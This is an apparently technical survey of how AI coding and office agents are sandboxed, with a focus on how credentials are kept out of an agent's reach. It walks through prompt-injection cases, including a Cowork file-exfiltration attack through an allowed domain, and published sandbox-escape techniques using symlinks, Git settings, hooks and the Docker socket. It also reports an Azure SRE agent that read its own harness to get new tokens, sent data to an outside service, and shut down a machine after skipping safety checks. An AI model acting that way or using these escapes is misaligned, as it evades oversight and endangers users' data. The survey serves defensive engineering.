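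| Claude Cowork | Folders the user shares, Claude's settings folder and the VM's own files | The same, unless the user shares a folder as read-only | Only listed destinations |
| Sandlock | Only listed paths | Only listed paths | Only listed destinations |

In the running example, an agent in either of the first two sandboxes can read the cloud key, but it can't send the key to the attacker unless someone approves the connection. The network rule is therefore the key's only protection. Anthropic notes that isolation doesn't change what an agent sends to its model. The model's provider therefore still receives the key.

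Allowing so much reading is mainly a convenience, since development tools keep libraries, settings and caches all over the disk, and a command that can't find them fails. Both companies offer stricter settings. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta in July 2026, that can block reading everywhere except the project and a minimal set of system folders. They can also hide files such as ".env" inside the project.

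Claude Code's sandbox can also block reads outside the project, but it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox and follow separate permission rules, so blocking sandboxed commands from reading the key doesn't stop the built-in tools from reading it. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a VM or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a package that applies the same restrictions to a whole program.

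Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands that stay within the sandbox's limits don't need approval. This figure doesn't directly measure how many attacks the sandbox stops, but with less approval fatigue, users may look more closely at the prompts that remain.

### How OpenAI built a sandbox for Windows

Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. Windows had nothing comparable that suited a coding agent, so until OpenAI built its own sandbox there, users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions.

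OpenAI engineer David Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the company rejected three existing tools. AppContainer, the Windows app sandbox, is for programs that know in advance what they need, whereas Codex may run any tool a developer has installed. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, is much stronger, but it would have separated Codex from the developer's real project and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include it. Integrity levels, a Windows feature, could have marked Codex as less trusted than ordinary programs, but the project folder would have needed the same low mark, which would have opened it to every other low-trust program on the machine.

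The first prototype ran Codex's commands under the user's own account but gave them an extra identity used only for the sandbox. Windows let a command write to a file only if both the user and this extra identity had permission. OpenAI gave the identity write access to the project, except for a few sensitive subfolders, so the kernel enforced the limits on writing.

Blocking the network was harder because the prototype had to work without administrator rights, which rules out most uses of the Windows firewall. OpenAI instead changed settings so that ordinary tools would send their traffic to an address where nothing was listening, and placed dummy versions of some connection programs where the system would find them before the real ones. This stopped a lot of normal traffic, but a program that ignored the settings or opened its own connection could still get through. Wiesen calls the protection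 "advisory" and says OpenAI didn't design it to withstand hostile code.

Windows couldn't apply a firewall rule to the extra identity alone. The current design therefore runs each command under one of two new Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Setup requires administrator rights once. Because the firewall enforces the network restriction by account, a command can no longer bypass it by ignoring a setting.

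A separate account would normally have protected the cloud key as well. But OpenAI wanted Codex to be able to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program lets the new accounts read the developer's home folder. The separation between accounts is therefore used only to restrict writing and network access.

### GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Execution Containers

GitHub (2026) announced a preview of sandboxes for its coding agent, Copilot, in June. The local version uses Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which applies a single policy using bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS and process isolation on Windows. MXC's separate Windows sessions also block an agent's access to the user's desktop, clipboard and keyboard input. The microVM options in MXC were still experimental in October 2026.

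Copilot's defaults are almost the reverse of Codex's. According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, the command-line version leaves the internet on but doesn't give the agent access to the whole home directory. The agent therefore can't read the cloud key unless the key is in one of the developer-tool folders that Copilot can read. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* notes that those folders can also hold package managers' access tokens, which sandboxed commands can read by default. With the internet on, whether such a token is protected depends on whether the user has turned off access to those folders or limited the sites the agent can contact.

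Copilot's list of permitted sites offers less protection on Windows than on Linux or the Mac. On the latter two, the operating system forces all connections from the sandbox through a proxy that checks them. On Windows, the sandbox relies on programs to follow the proxy settings, and a program that ignores them can connect directly. OpenAI abandoned its first network block because of this weakness.

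### Virtual machines for coding and office work

Docker Sandboxes runs each agent in its own microVM. By default, Docker shares the current project folder with the VM but not the rest of the home directory, so the agent can't reach the developer's cloud key there. Docker's *Default security posture* says that network access is blocked unless a rule allows it. The agent also gets a private copy of the Docker engine, so it can build and run containers without access to the host's Docker socket, which would be dangerous to share.

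The project is much more exposed. In the default mode, the agent works directly on the developer's files, so its changes appear on the laptop immediately. Docker advises treating these changes like those of an untrusted contributor, partly because programs on the laptop may later run some of the changed files. In clone mode, the agent works on a private copy of the repository, and the developer chooses which changes to bring back. This protects the original from changes, but anything inside the VM can still read the whole project folder, including a ".env" file ignored by Git.

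Docker also keeps some connections to the host open. Programs in the VM can write text to the user's clipboard but can't read it. By default, they can sign data through the SSH agent that holds the user's keys, but they can't read the keys.

Anthropic chooses how to isolate an agent partly by who has to supervise it. The code that Claude runs for users of claude.ai, its chat site, runs in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and has no access to anyone's laptop. The risk is to Anthropic and its other customers, who share the servers. Claude Code's users are mostly programmers who can judge a command, so Anthropic gave them a lighter sandbox and lets them approve exceptions. Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't judge a command, and Anthropic concluded that they needed a fixed boundary.

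Cowork uses a full virtual machine on the user's computer. The user chooses which folders to share and whether Claude may read them, change them, or change them without deleting anything. Credentials stay in the host's keychain. Anthropic lists six protective mechanisms, two of which operate outside the VM's kernel and would still work if the agent took over that kernel. Anthropic kept the other four simple because those two provide most of the protection.

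At first, Cowork ran the whole agent, including its loop, inside a VM. No program outside the VM could authorize a command to run unconfined, so neither a persuasive prompt injection nor a tired user could obtain an exception. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept the VM for running code.

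Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the VM still controls which files and network connections code the agent runs can reach. That is reasonable for the code, but the loop now handles the model's output on the user's computer. A flaw in the loop could therefore expose the host directly, when before it would have exposed only the VM. Whether the original guarantee against exceptions still holds depends on what the loop can do without going through the VM.

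Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which connect an agent to other software on the computer, out of the VM. They were hard to inspect there, VM updates broke them, and some needed access to databases on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software that a user installs. A sandbox does not confine what an agent does through tools that run outside it. Docker's local tool servers also run on the host, while Copilot runs them inside its sandbox by default.

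### Sandlock and the cost of confinement

Sandlock combines Landlock and seccomp without namespaces, containers or administrator rights. The kernel enforces rules that can be set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervising process outside the sandbox decides the rest, such as whether a connection leads to a permitted site. If neither can enforce a rule safely, Sandlock refuses the operation.

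Wang and Zheng measured the overhead of Sandlock and Docker on an ordinary Linux workstation. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run the same trivial command. Redis, a database that makes heavy use of the operating system, handled about 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without it, which is within the normal variation between runs. In Docker, Redis ran at about 76% of its normal speed.

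Checking each network message takes longer. When the supervisor had to do this, the round-trip time for a short message rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added delay hardly matters for an agent, since a single model call takes at least a tenth of a second.

In ten tests, Sandlock handled each operation as its rules required. For instance, it prevented a command from reading outside its listed folders or connecting to an unlisted host. These tests show that the rules take effect, but not that they would withstand a determined attack. Wang and Zheng assume that the kernel has no exploitable flaws and recommend a microVM for hostile programs from different customers. They ran Python, Node and a few other common tools successfully, but have not yet tested the many less common ones that agents use.

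Sandlock can also give each step of a task different limits. Installing a package needs the internet, but running the tests afterwards may not, so Sandlock can cut off the network when the tests begin. One step can read private data without network access, while another uses the network but has no direct access to the data. The operating system can then enforce the kind of separation that CaMeL depends on. Sandlock doesn't check what one step passes to the next, so a compromised first step can still pass on misleading or secret material.

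Sandlock can capture a command's file changes in a separate layer while the command behaves as if it had changed the real files. The user can then keep or discard the changes. Discarding them doesn't undo network requests that the command has already sent.

### Exceptions and failures

Some commands won't work in a sandbox, so most products provide a way to run them outside it. Claude Code can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox if the user, a classifier or an existing rule approves the retry, depending on the user's settings. Copilot offers a similar choice and can also switch the sandbox off for the rest of the session. Protection for these commands depends on the approval. Administrators can turn off the exceptions in both products, but some commands will then fail.

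Products also behave differently when the sandbox can't start. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, so a developer who has switched the sandbox on may be working without one. A setting makes the program stop instead. Copilot refuses to run commands if the computer can't enforce the chosen policy, and Codex does the same on the Mac if Seatbelt can't enforce the policy. Refusing follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

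### What the host can no longer see

Many companies install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. It normally relies on the computer's kernel to report which programs start and which files they open. When a program runs in a VM, those events happen in a different kernel. Companies evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why their software couldn't monitor activity inside the VM. The isolation that contained Claude also kept the software out, so all of Claude's work in the VM appeared on the host as the activity of one large program.

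Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork afterwards, but says these do not replace live monitoring. A log can help investigators learn what an agent did with a file, but by then the file may have been deleted or leaked.

This problem is less severe with the lighter sandboxes because their commands run as ordinary processes on the host. Microsoft's separate sessions go further and record an agent's actions under its own account. A company choosing between the two approaches is weighing the chance that an agent escapes against the chance that it does damage within its permissions that nobody notices in time.

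## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A sandbox that leaves out the home directory keeps the cloud key away from the developer's agent, but sometimes the agent needs the access it provides. For example, if the bug appears only when the service runs in the cloud, the agent has to read the service's logs there, which requires a valid credential. Several products now let an agent use a credential that it cannot read.

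A design can stop an agent from seeing a secret, from using it at all, or from using it for the wrong purpose. Suppose the developer moves the cloud key into a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy adds the key to every request the agent sends to the cloud provider. If the hidden passage in the bug report contains an instruction to send the key to the attacker, the agent has no key to send. But if the instruction is to delete the service's data, the agent sends an ordinary deletion request, the proxy adds the key, and the provider deletes the data.

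Hiding the key is still worthwhile because an attacker who copies it no longer needs the agent. An attacker who can only steer the agent needs it to keep running and the proxy to keep accepting its requests, so the developer can end the attack by stopping the agent, although this won't bring back deleted data.

Not letting the agent use credentials at all is safer when the task allows it. According to Docker, a new Docker sandbox has no credentials until the user provides some. A sandbox without credentials would almost have been enough for the original bug fix, which needed only the report, the code and the tests, but most agents need at least one key, for the service that runs their model.

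### A proxy that adds the secret

Docker's *Manage credentials* explains how a proxy can supply that key, or any other:

1. The developer gives Docker the secret on the host, and Docker stores it in the system keychain.
2. Inside the VM, programs find a placeholder where they would normally find the secret.
3. A program in the VM sends its request as usual. The placeholder goes in a header, one of the labelled lines at the top of a web request.
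4. The request reaches a proxy on the host, which checks whether the network policy permits the destination and whether it holds a secret for that service.
5. The proxy writes the real secret into the header and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.

This redirection is simple, and existing programs work without changes. The proxy runs outside the VM, so a compromised agent would have to escape the VM before it could read the proxy's memory or change its rules.

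Replacing a header works for bearer tokens, but programs use an AWS access key to sign requests, so a proxy would have to produce the signature itself. Docker's built-in list covers GitHub, Google and nine AI companies, but not AWS.

The proxy selects secrets mainly by domain. If the developer stores a GitHub token, the proxy adds it to requests for six GitHub domains. An agent that needs the token to propose a code change can therefore also do anything else the token permits. By default, every sandbox on the computer can use a stored service secret, though the developer can restrict it to one sandbox.

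Docker is stricter about third-party kits, packages that set up a sandbox for a particular agent or tool. The user has to approve each domain that will receive a credential, and if nobody is there to answer, the sandbox starts without the credential. A kit can also request a credential for installation only. The proxy then stops adding it before the agent starts, unless the agent needs another credential for the same domain.

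Cloudflare offers a more flexible version, in which the customer's code can record, change or cancel each request. Such a proxy could let the agent read logs while blocking deletions, but someone has to write that rule and update it as the service changes.

### How secrets can get back into the sandbox

A service sometimes repeats a secret in its reply, for example in an error message that quotes the original request. Docker's proxy searches replies for custom secrets, which users set up for services outside the standard arrangement, and masks any copies it recognises. Docker warns that this filtering "cannot guarantee" secrecy, because a service can transform a secret in ways the filter misses.

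Docker has also narrowed where it inserts custom secrets. In August 2026, its proxy replaced the placeholder with the real secret anywhere in a request, but by December it did so only in particular headers. This is safer because services often store or display request bodies, where other people might be able to read the secret.

Docker can fetch a secret when needed, rather than storing it, by running a helper program on the host, such as a password manager's command-line tool. Docker tells users to keep these helpers, and any files they load, outside the folders that a sandbox can write to. Otherwise the agent could alter a program that runs on the host and handles the secret, which would violate Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof.

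A process can use an SSH key without being able to read it. By default, Docker lets any process in the sandbox request signatures from the host's SSH agent, the program that holds the user's keys. A compromised AI agent can't copy a key this way, but it can sign in to servers that accept the key if the network policy permits the connection. It can also sign code changes in the user's name, so a valid signature no longer proves that the user approved them. Users can turn off access to the SSH agent.

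A proxy protects only the copy of the secret it holds. If a settings file in the project folder contains another copy, the agent can read the secret there.

### A weaker token for each session

Claude Cowork also keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, but it gives the VM a real credential. According to Anthropic, the VM receives a token for each session that has fewer rights than the user's own credentials and can be revoked without disabling them.

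This design accepts some risk that someone could steal the token, but limits what a thief could do with it. The protection depends on the token's permissions and how long it lasts. The token doesn't limit what the agent can do through connectors to other services, which the user adds separately.

### Files that left through an allowed domain

Cowork also relies on egress control, which limits where a sandboxed process may connect and with what. Its VM could contact only listed domains. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it.

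In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attacker could use that domain to steal files (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). A malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic using the attacker's key. The filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

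The filter checked where the request was going, but not whose account it used. Hiding the user's credentials could not have prevented this, because the attacker supplied a credential instead of stealing one. The sandbox also worked as intended, since Claude read only files that the user had shared and connected only to a domain that Anthropic had approved.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy, which intercepts traffic to its API and passes only requests that carry the VM's own session token. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

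Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM instead of on its own servers because those servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from other programs' requests. Inside the VM, the proxy can compare each request with the token the session received. However, the proxy there depends on the VM's kernel to keep the agent's programs from interfering with it. Docker's proxy doesn't have this weakness because it runs on the host.

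Anthropic now treats each entry on its domain allowlist as granting access to every function the agent can reach at that domain. It had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. By allowing its API's address, it had unintentionally allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

A single allowlist entry can grant broad access. Docker warns that its default list includes a pattern covering all of Google's API domains, which offer many services besides AI. An older version of Docker's documentation advised users to allow only domains they trust with their data. The Cowork case shows that this isn't enough, because users trusted Anthropic with their data but had no reason to trust every other Anthropic customer.

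Narrower network rules can help. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* recommends allowing access to one storage area instead of a cloud provider's whole network. It also suggests cutting off access to package servers after trusted setup is complete and before any model-written code runs.

### When the filter itself fails

Cowork's filter correctly enforced a rule that was too broad. Filters can also fail to enforce their rules. According to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*, a bug in Anthropic's sandbox runtime left the network limits off when the policy listed no allowed domains. A user who allowed no domains could therefore have an unrestricted connection. Anthropic has fixed the bug.

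In October 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that researchers had found an unpatched flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data outside the approved networks. It reported no known exploitation.

The filter that let files out of Cowork was Anthropic's own software, not one of the long-tested isolation tools. Credential proxies are also fairly new, and they hold the secrets, so a flaw in one could be more serious than a flaw in a filter.

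The damage from a failed filter depends on what is in the sandbox. If the developer's cloud key is outside it, the attacker can get the project's files but not the key. The default sandboxes of Claude Code and Codex let the agent read the key, so the same failure would expose both.

### CapSeal: asking a broker to act

A list of domains cannot distinguish between requests to the same address, such as a model query and a file upload. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, April 2026) describes a stricter design. The agent asks a broker, a trusted process outside the agent, to perform a typed operation, which is one whose permitted form somebody has defined in advance. The agent never sends an authenticated request itself.

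1. The agent opens a session. The broker gets the identity of the calling process from the operating system, so the process can't pretend to be another one.
2. The agent requests a capability. It states which secret it wants to use and for what, such as one kind of request to one path on one server.
3. The broker's policy grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval.
4. If the policy grants the request, the agent receives a handle, a reference that works only in that session.
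5. The agent submits the handle with the contents of the request. The broker checks that the handle is still valid, that the agent hasn't used it too often, and that the message isn't a copy of an earlier one.
6. The broker checks the request against the handle's scope. It then adds the secret, performs the operation and removes any credentials from the reply.
7. The broker records the operation in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

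For web requests, the broker checks the method (for instance, whether the request reads or changes something), server, path, size and headers, and compares the body with a template of allowed fields. A handle for asking a model a question therefore can't upload a file. The broker also rejects any request with an authorisation header supplied by the agent, so an attacker couldn't use the broker to send files with their own key, as happened in Cowork.

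CapSeal handles SSH more strictly than Docker does. Jin and colleagues argue that access to an SSH agent would give the AI agent a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit, so CapSeal's broker runs the remote command itself. The handle specifies the server, the account, how the command must begin, the maximum number of arguments and the maximum length of the output. The broker also verifies the server's cryptographic identity in case somebody has redirected the connection. Developers whose tools rely on a forwarded SSH agent would have to change how they work.

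In the running example, the developer could let the agent read logs from one service and nothing else. The broker would then refuse a deletion even though the underlying key allows it. But the agent proposes the scope of each capability, so this works only if the broker's policy rules out proposals that are too broad.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. Their scripted prompts were requests for a legitimate operation, attempts to make the agent reveal a secret, or attempts to make it use a secret outside the permitted scope.

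| Test | Two systems with direct access | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed the web API key | 100% of trials | 0% |
| Revealed the SSH key | 0% | 0% |
| Used either credential outside its scope | 0% | 0% |
| Completed legitimate requests | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows an improvement, and it follows almost directly from the design, since an agent can't reveal a key it never had. Jin and colleagues observed no misuse in the systems without a broker, so the tests can't show whether CapSeal's checks on requests reduce it. Those checks are the main difference between CapSeal and a simpler proxy.

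Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. CapSeal raised the typical time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds, and for an SSH command from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. These tests used servers on the local machine and an already open SSH connection, so the added delay would be a much smaller share of a real request over the internet. CapSeal was also faster than two other checking systems, which the researchers had rebuilt from public descriptions and ran without a live model.

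CapSeal's guarantees depend on the broker, its policy, its secret store and the operating system. They don't hold against an attacker with administrator rights on the same machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace its program.

### Azure SRE Agent: credentials for one operation

In August 2026, Microsoft described how it had redesigned credentials for Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in customers' cloud systems. The changes followed four incidents, and none of them involved an attacker:

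- During a test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the source code of its own harness, worked out how to request a new token, and asked a researcher to complete the sign-in. It then saved the new tokens to its own files.
- The agent couldn't read a screenshot, so it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The image came from a test, but it could have contained a customer's data.
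- The agent found a password in a customer's code. It repeated the password in its report and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone.
- The agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. When a logging service failed after the third, the agent relied on its memory of a similar case and shut the machine down anyway.

In the first incident, the harness and the model's code shared a machine, so the agent could inspect the software that was supposed to control its access. Microsoft moved the agent's tools and any code the model writes into a microVM, and kept the harness, its policies and the credentials outside. It also blocked outgoing connections by default, which would have stopped the screenshot from reaching the text-recognition service.

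Microsoft decided that a list of permitted destinations would not protect credentials inside the microVM, because a thief would often send them somewhere the agent has to reach, such as GitHub. It adopted the rule that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them".

When a tool asks for a credential in its usual way, it receives a handle that is useless by itself. A proxy outside the microVM checks the handle and adds a short-lived credential to the outgoing request. Each handle has four limits:

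- It works only for the tool call that requested it.
- It works only at the approved destination. A handle for one code repository can't reach another.
- It works only for the approved operation. A handle for uploading one branch of a project doesn't let the agent administer the repository.
- It works once.

Docker's placeholder, by comparison, works for any number of requests to a service's domains. If the developer's agent followed the hidden passage and tried to publish the project in the attacker's repository, Microsoft's proxy would refuse a handle meant for the developer's repository.

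Microsoft's documentation is unclear about where the credentials go. In one place, it describes a separate identity service that issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token and the tool never handles it. The difference matters because a compromised agent might be able to read a token that enters the process. Tokens for individual tool calls work once, but those for the agent's cloud identity last about an hour.

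The documentation also says the design makes credential theft "structurally impossible". That is too strong even if the proxy works perfectly, because a legitimate command can return a password or key in its output. This is how the agent memorised the customer's password. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets before the model receives the output, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

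### A valid credential and a harmful action

Handles would not have prevented the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because the agent had permission to shut it down and did so in the normal way. A narrow credential can still authorise a harmful action. For example, a single-use handle for deleting one database is as narrow as a handle for reading one log.

Microsoft therefore has a separate rule for actions. The agent can read without approval, needs a person's approval to change anything, and can't delete. In the running example, this rule would protect the cloud data from deletion no matter what the bug report contained. The agent could still make other harmful changes if a tired user approved them.

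Microsoft considers the rule too blunt because it treats restarting a test machine like changing a critical system. It is building a guard outside the agent's reasoning loop that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and lets low-risk actions proceed. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. The guard can be wrong about the evidence an agent presents, while a fixed ban on deletion applies regardless of that evidence. Microsoft itself says it prefers fixed rules to a model's judgement.

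The product also lets the agent exceed its permissions. When the agent's identity lacks the rights for an operation, it can ask the user to approve the operation, which then runs with the user's credentials. Microsoft doesn't keep those credentials afterwards. But while the operation runs, it is limited by the user's rights instead of the agent's, and the protection depends on whether the user understands the request.

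Several people can share one Azure SRE Agent, so Microsoft also limits each session to the rights of the person using it, to avoid creating a confused deputy. Microsoft admits that its controls have had gaps. One, since fixed, let the agent carry out a blocked action through a route that skipped the check. Microsoft's account includes no tests or measurements of how well the new design resists attacks.

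### Where the boundary lies

If the proxy is outside the sandbox and works correctly, the cloud key is behind a security boundary, so a compromised agent can't read the key or alter the proxy that holds it. The data in the cloud account is a separate asset. Only the proxy's policy and the permissions that the cloud provider enforces can protect that data from a request that carries the key.

The proxy's policy can be tailored to the current task, such as by allowing access to one log for the next ten minutes and refusing everything else, even if the key has full rights. But the proxy has to interpret each service's requests correctly, and it can check only the requests that pass through it. If the agent finds another copy of the key and a route around the proxy, it can use the key without the policy's limits.

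The cloud provider checks every request, including one sent from another computer with stolen credentials, and knows exactly what each operation will do. When Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent connects to another company's cloud, the connection determines which identity the agent can sign in as, and that cloud's permissions determine what the identity can access. Google Cloud, for example, refuses changes unless its own permissions allow them, even if the customer has selected write access in Microsoft's settings. AWS customers can also write rules that distinguish requests arriving through AWS's server for agents from direct requests.

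These permissions usually change more slowly than tasks do, and someone has to create an identity with the right permissions. If the developer gives the agent an identity that can only read the service's logs, the hidden passage can't make the agent delete anything, even if both the sandbox and the proxy fail. It could still make the agent read logs that the task doesn't require and reveal their contents wherever the agent is allowed to write.

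When a request is permitted, neither the proxy nor the cloud provider can determine whether the developer wanted it. If the developer puts the existing long-term key behind a proxy that checks only the domain, an attacker can't steal the key through the proxy, but a compromised agent can do anything in the cloud account that the developer can.

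## When a check approves a name and something else takes effect

Most of the protections described so far depend on checking a request. A sandbox checks whether a path lies inside the project, an allowlist checks the name of a command, and a user reads a description of what the agent wants to do. These checks help only if what passes the check is also what takes effect.

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many published attacks on coding agents to one cause. A check approves a name, such as a path or the text of a command. A later step turns that name into an object, such as the file the kernel opens or the behaviour the command's options select. If the two steps interpret the name differently, or its meaning changes between them, the agent can act on something nobody approved.

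### An old problem with files

Suppose an ordinary user asks a privileged program to write to a file in a shared folder. The program checks that the path leads to a harmless file and then opens it. The kernel looks up the path separately for each step, so another process can replace the file between the two with a symbolic link, or symlink, a small file that redirects to another path. The program then writes to whatever the link points at. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Wiz's *GhostApproval* notes that symlinks have caused trouble since the early days of Unix.

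A more careful check doesn't help if the change happens after it. The usual remedy is to open the file once, check the opened file, and keep using it instead of looking up its name again. Capsicum's file descriptors also refer to an open file rather than a path.

Some early sandboxes had this flaw too. They intercepted a program's requests to the kernel and approved or refused them, but the kernel read the file name again after the check. A later system, Ostia, had a trusted helper carry out the sensitive requests itself.

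Agents make the problem worse because an attacker can steer them into creating misleading names. An agent can also start a program that changes a folder while another component is checking it.

### Five forms in coding agents

File paths are the most familiar example. A rule that protects a project's ".env" file by name has to account for the file's other names. A symlink with a harmless name may point to it. A hard link gives the file a second, equally valid name, so there is no link to trace back. On a Mac's default file system, ".ENV" opens the same file. Anthropic warns that a program has to follow symlinks before it validates a path, because a link inside a shared folder can otherwise lead outside that folder.

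Command arguments cause a similar problem, because an allowlist may recognise only the start of a command while the program acts on all of it. Git, which most developers use to record a project's history, has commands that normally just display information but can write files or run other programs when given certain options. It also accepts shortened option names, so a list of forbidden spellings can miss some. Interpreters such as Python are even harder to check, because they can take a whole program as an argument. Commey concludes that no check on arguments can make an interpreter safe.

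Repository settings can name programs for Git to run, such as one that compares two versions of a file. A command that seems only to report a project's status may therefore run a program chosen by whoever wrote the settings. Git also looks for repositories on its own, so if an agent runs it in a folder that resembles a repository, Git may load that folder's settings instead of the project's. Commey cites one disclosure about repository settings that affected seven agents. Check Point Research's *OpenAI Codex CLI Command Injection Vulnerability* describes the same kind of misplaced trust, which let files supplied by a project determine what Codex executed.

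Other tools may later run the files that an agent leaves behind. Some editors run tasks when a developer opens a folder. Many agents support hooks, which are commands that run at set moments, such as the end of a turn. Python extensions look for virtual environments, which are folders that hold a project's own Python interpreter and libraries, and run the interpreters they find. All these tools normally run outside the agent's sandbox with the developer's full permissions. Some recognise a folder by its contents, so a rule that protects only the usual folder name can miss a folder they will use.

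Approvals fail when a person agrees to one action and the agent takes another. In July 2026, the security company Wiz described a flaw it called GhostApproval. A malicious repository could disguise a symlink as an ordinary project file, and the approval dialog showed the link's name instead of the file the agent would change. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* lists Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf as affected. Anthropic had added a symlink warning to Claude Code in February, according to Forkast.

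A dialog can also mislead when it shows the correct command. Docker describes a flaw in the AI code editor Cursor, disclosed in January 2026, that let the agent change environment variables without the user's approval. Those variables affected what later commands did, so a developer could approve an ordinary Git command and run an attacker's code.

### Settings that took effect before the user decided

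Researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code's trust prompt between mid-2025 and January 2026, all caused by steps happening in the wrong order. In the simplest case, a developer copies a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contains an attacker's hook. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook would already have run by the time the developer could refuse.

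In the other two cases, Claude Code also processed material from the folder before the user had accepted it. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying this processing until the user agrees. It advises other developers to treat opening a project, loading its settings and accepting connections from programs on the same computer as they would a request from the internet.

Putting the steps in the right order closes this kind of gap completely, but only if the developers find every piece of code that runs early. The decision at the trust prompt is also very broad. A user who trusts a folder in order to read its code may be accepting every hook in its settings.

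### Pillar Security's seven findings

In July 2026, Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, published seven ways to get around the sandboxes and approval systems of four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line agent) and Antigravity (an AI code editor). In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) group the findings into four failure modes.

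A denylist permits whatever it does not forbid. Antigravity used this kind of policy with Seatbelt on the Mac. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* that the policy left open operating system features that could start a program outside the sandbox. The principle of fail-safe defaults would have required an allowlist instead.

Another failure mode is project settings that other programs treat as instructions to run something. Four of the findings fit this description:

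- Antigravity stopped the agent from writing some of the editor's sensitive settings files but missed the one that defines automatic tasks. The editor could run such a task the next time the user opened the project, according to Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*.
- Cursor could run hooks from a settings file in Claude Code's format without asking for the approval that a command from the agent would have needed. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, blames a compatibility feature that bypassed Cursor's normal controls.
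- Cursor's sandbox protected Git's settings at their usual path, but Git allows a repository to keep them elsewhere. Cohen (2026), in *Git directories do not have to be called .git*, describes this as protecting a spelling instead of a repository. Cursor's own Git extension later loaded the unprotected settings outside the sandbox.
- Cursor's agent could replace the interpreter in a Python virtual environment, and an extension outside the sandbox then ran the replacement.

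The third failure mode is trusting a command by its name. Codex had a list of supposedly harmless commands that skipped both the sandbox and the approval prompt. One of them displays a project's history but can also write files when run with a certain option. Fogel (2026) points out in *GitPwned* that the other protections all relied on this list, so nothing else could catch a mistake in it.

The last is the local daemon, a background service that acts for other programs. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all used sandboxes that forbade everything by default, but under some settings the agent could still connect to Docker's service on the host. That service could reach the user's files, which the agent could not access directly.

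| Product | What the agent could exploit | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | A sandbox policy that allowed too much | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | Automatic editor tasks | Google lowered the severity |
| Cursor | Hooks in Claude Code's format | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Git settings in an unusual place | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A replaced Python interpreter | Fixed |
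| Codex | A command trusted by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's service on the host | Each vendor ruled differently |

### How the vendors ruled

Pillar's summary lists the Docker finding as fixed, but *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that vendors responded differently. Cursor rated it high severity and changed its product. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to give it an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It explained that Codex's current permission system blocks such connections unless the user explicitly allows them. The Gemini CLI team did not consider it a bug because the documentation already described the risk.

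These rulings show the same disagreement as the earlier dispute over what Microsoft should call a boundary. The attack worked in nearly the same way in all three products, so the rulings differed mostly because of what each vendor thought it had promised. OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because network access is off by default in Codex and the demonstration needed it on. Cursor's users also had to turn on network access for automatic commands for the attack to work.

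Google downgraded both Antigravity findings as difficult to exploit because an attacker would have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository with hidden instructions. Google did not patch either one, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. The article also reports Pillar's reply that trusting a poisoned repository is an everyday risk for people who use these tools.

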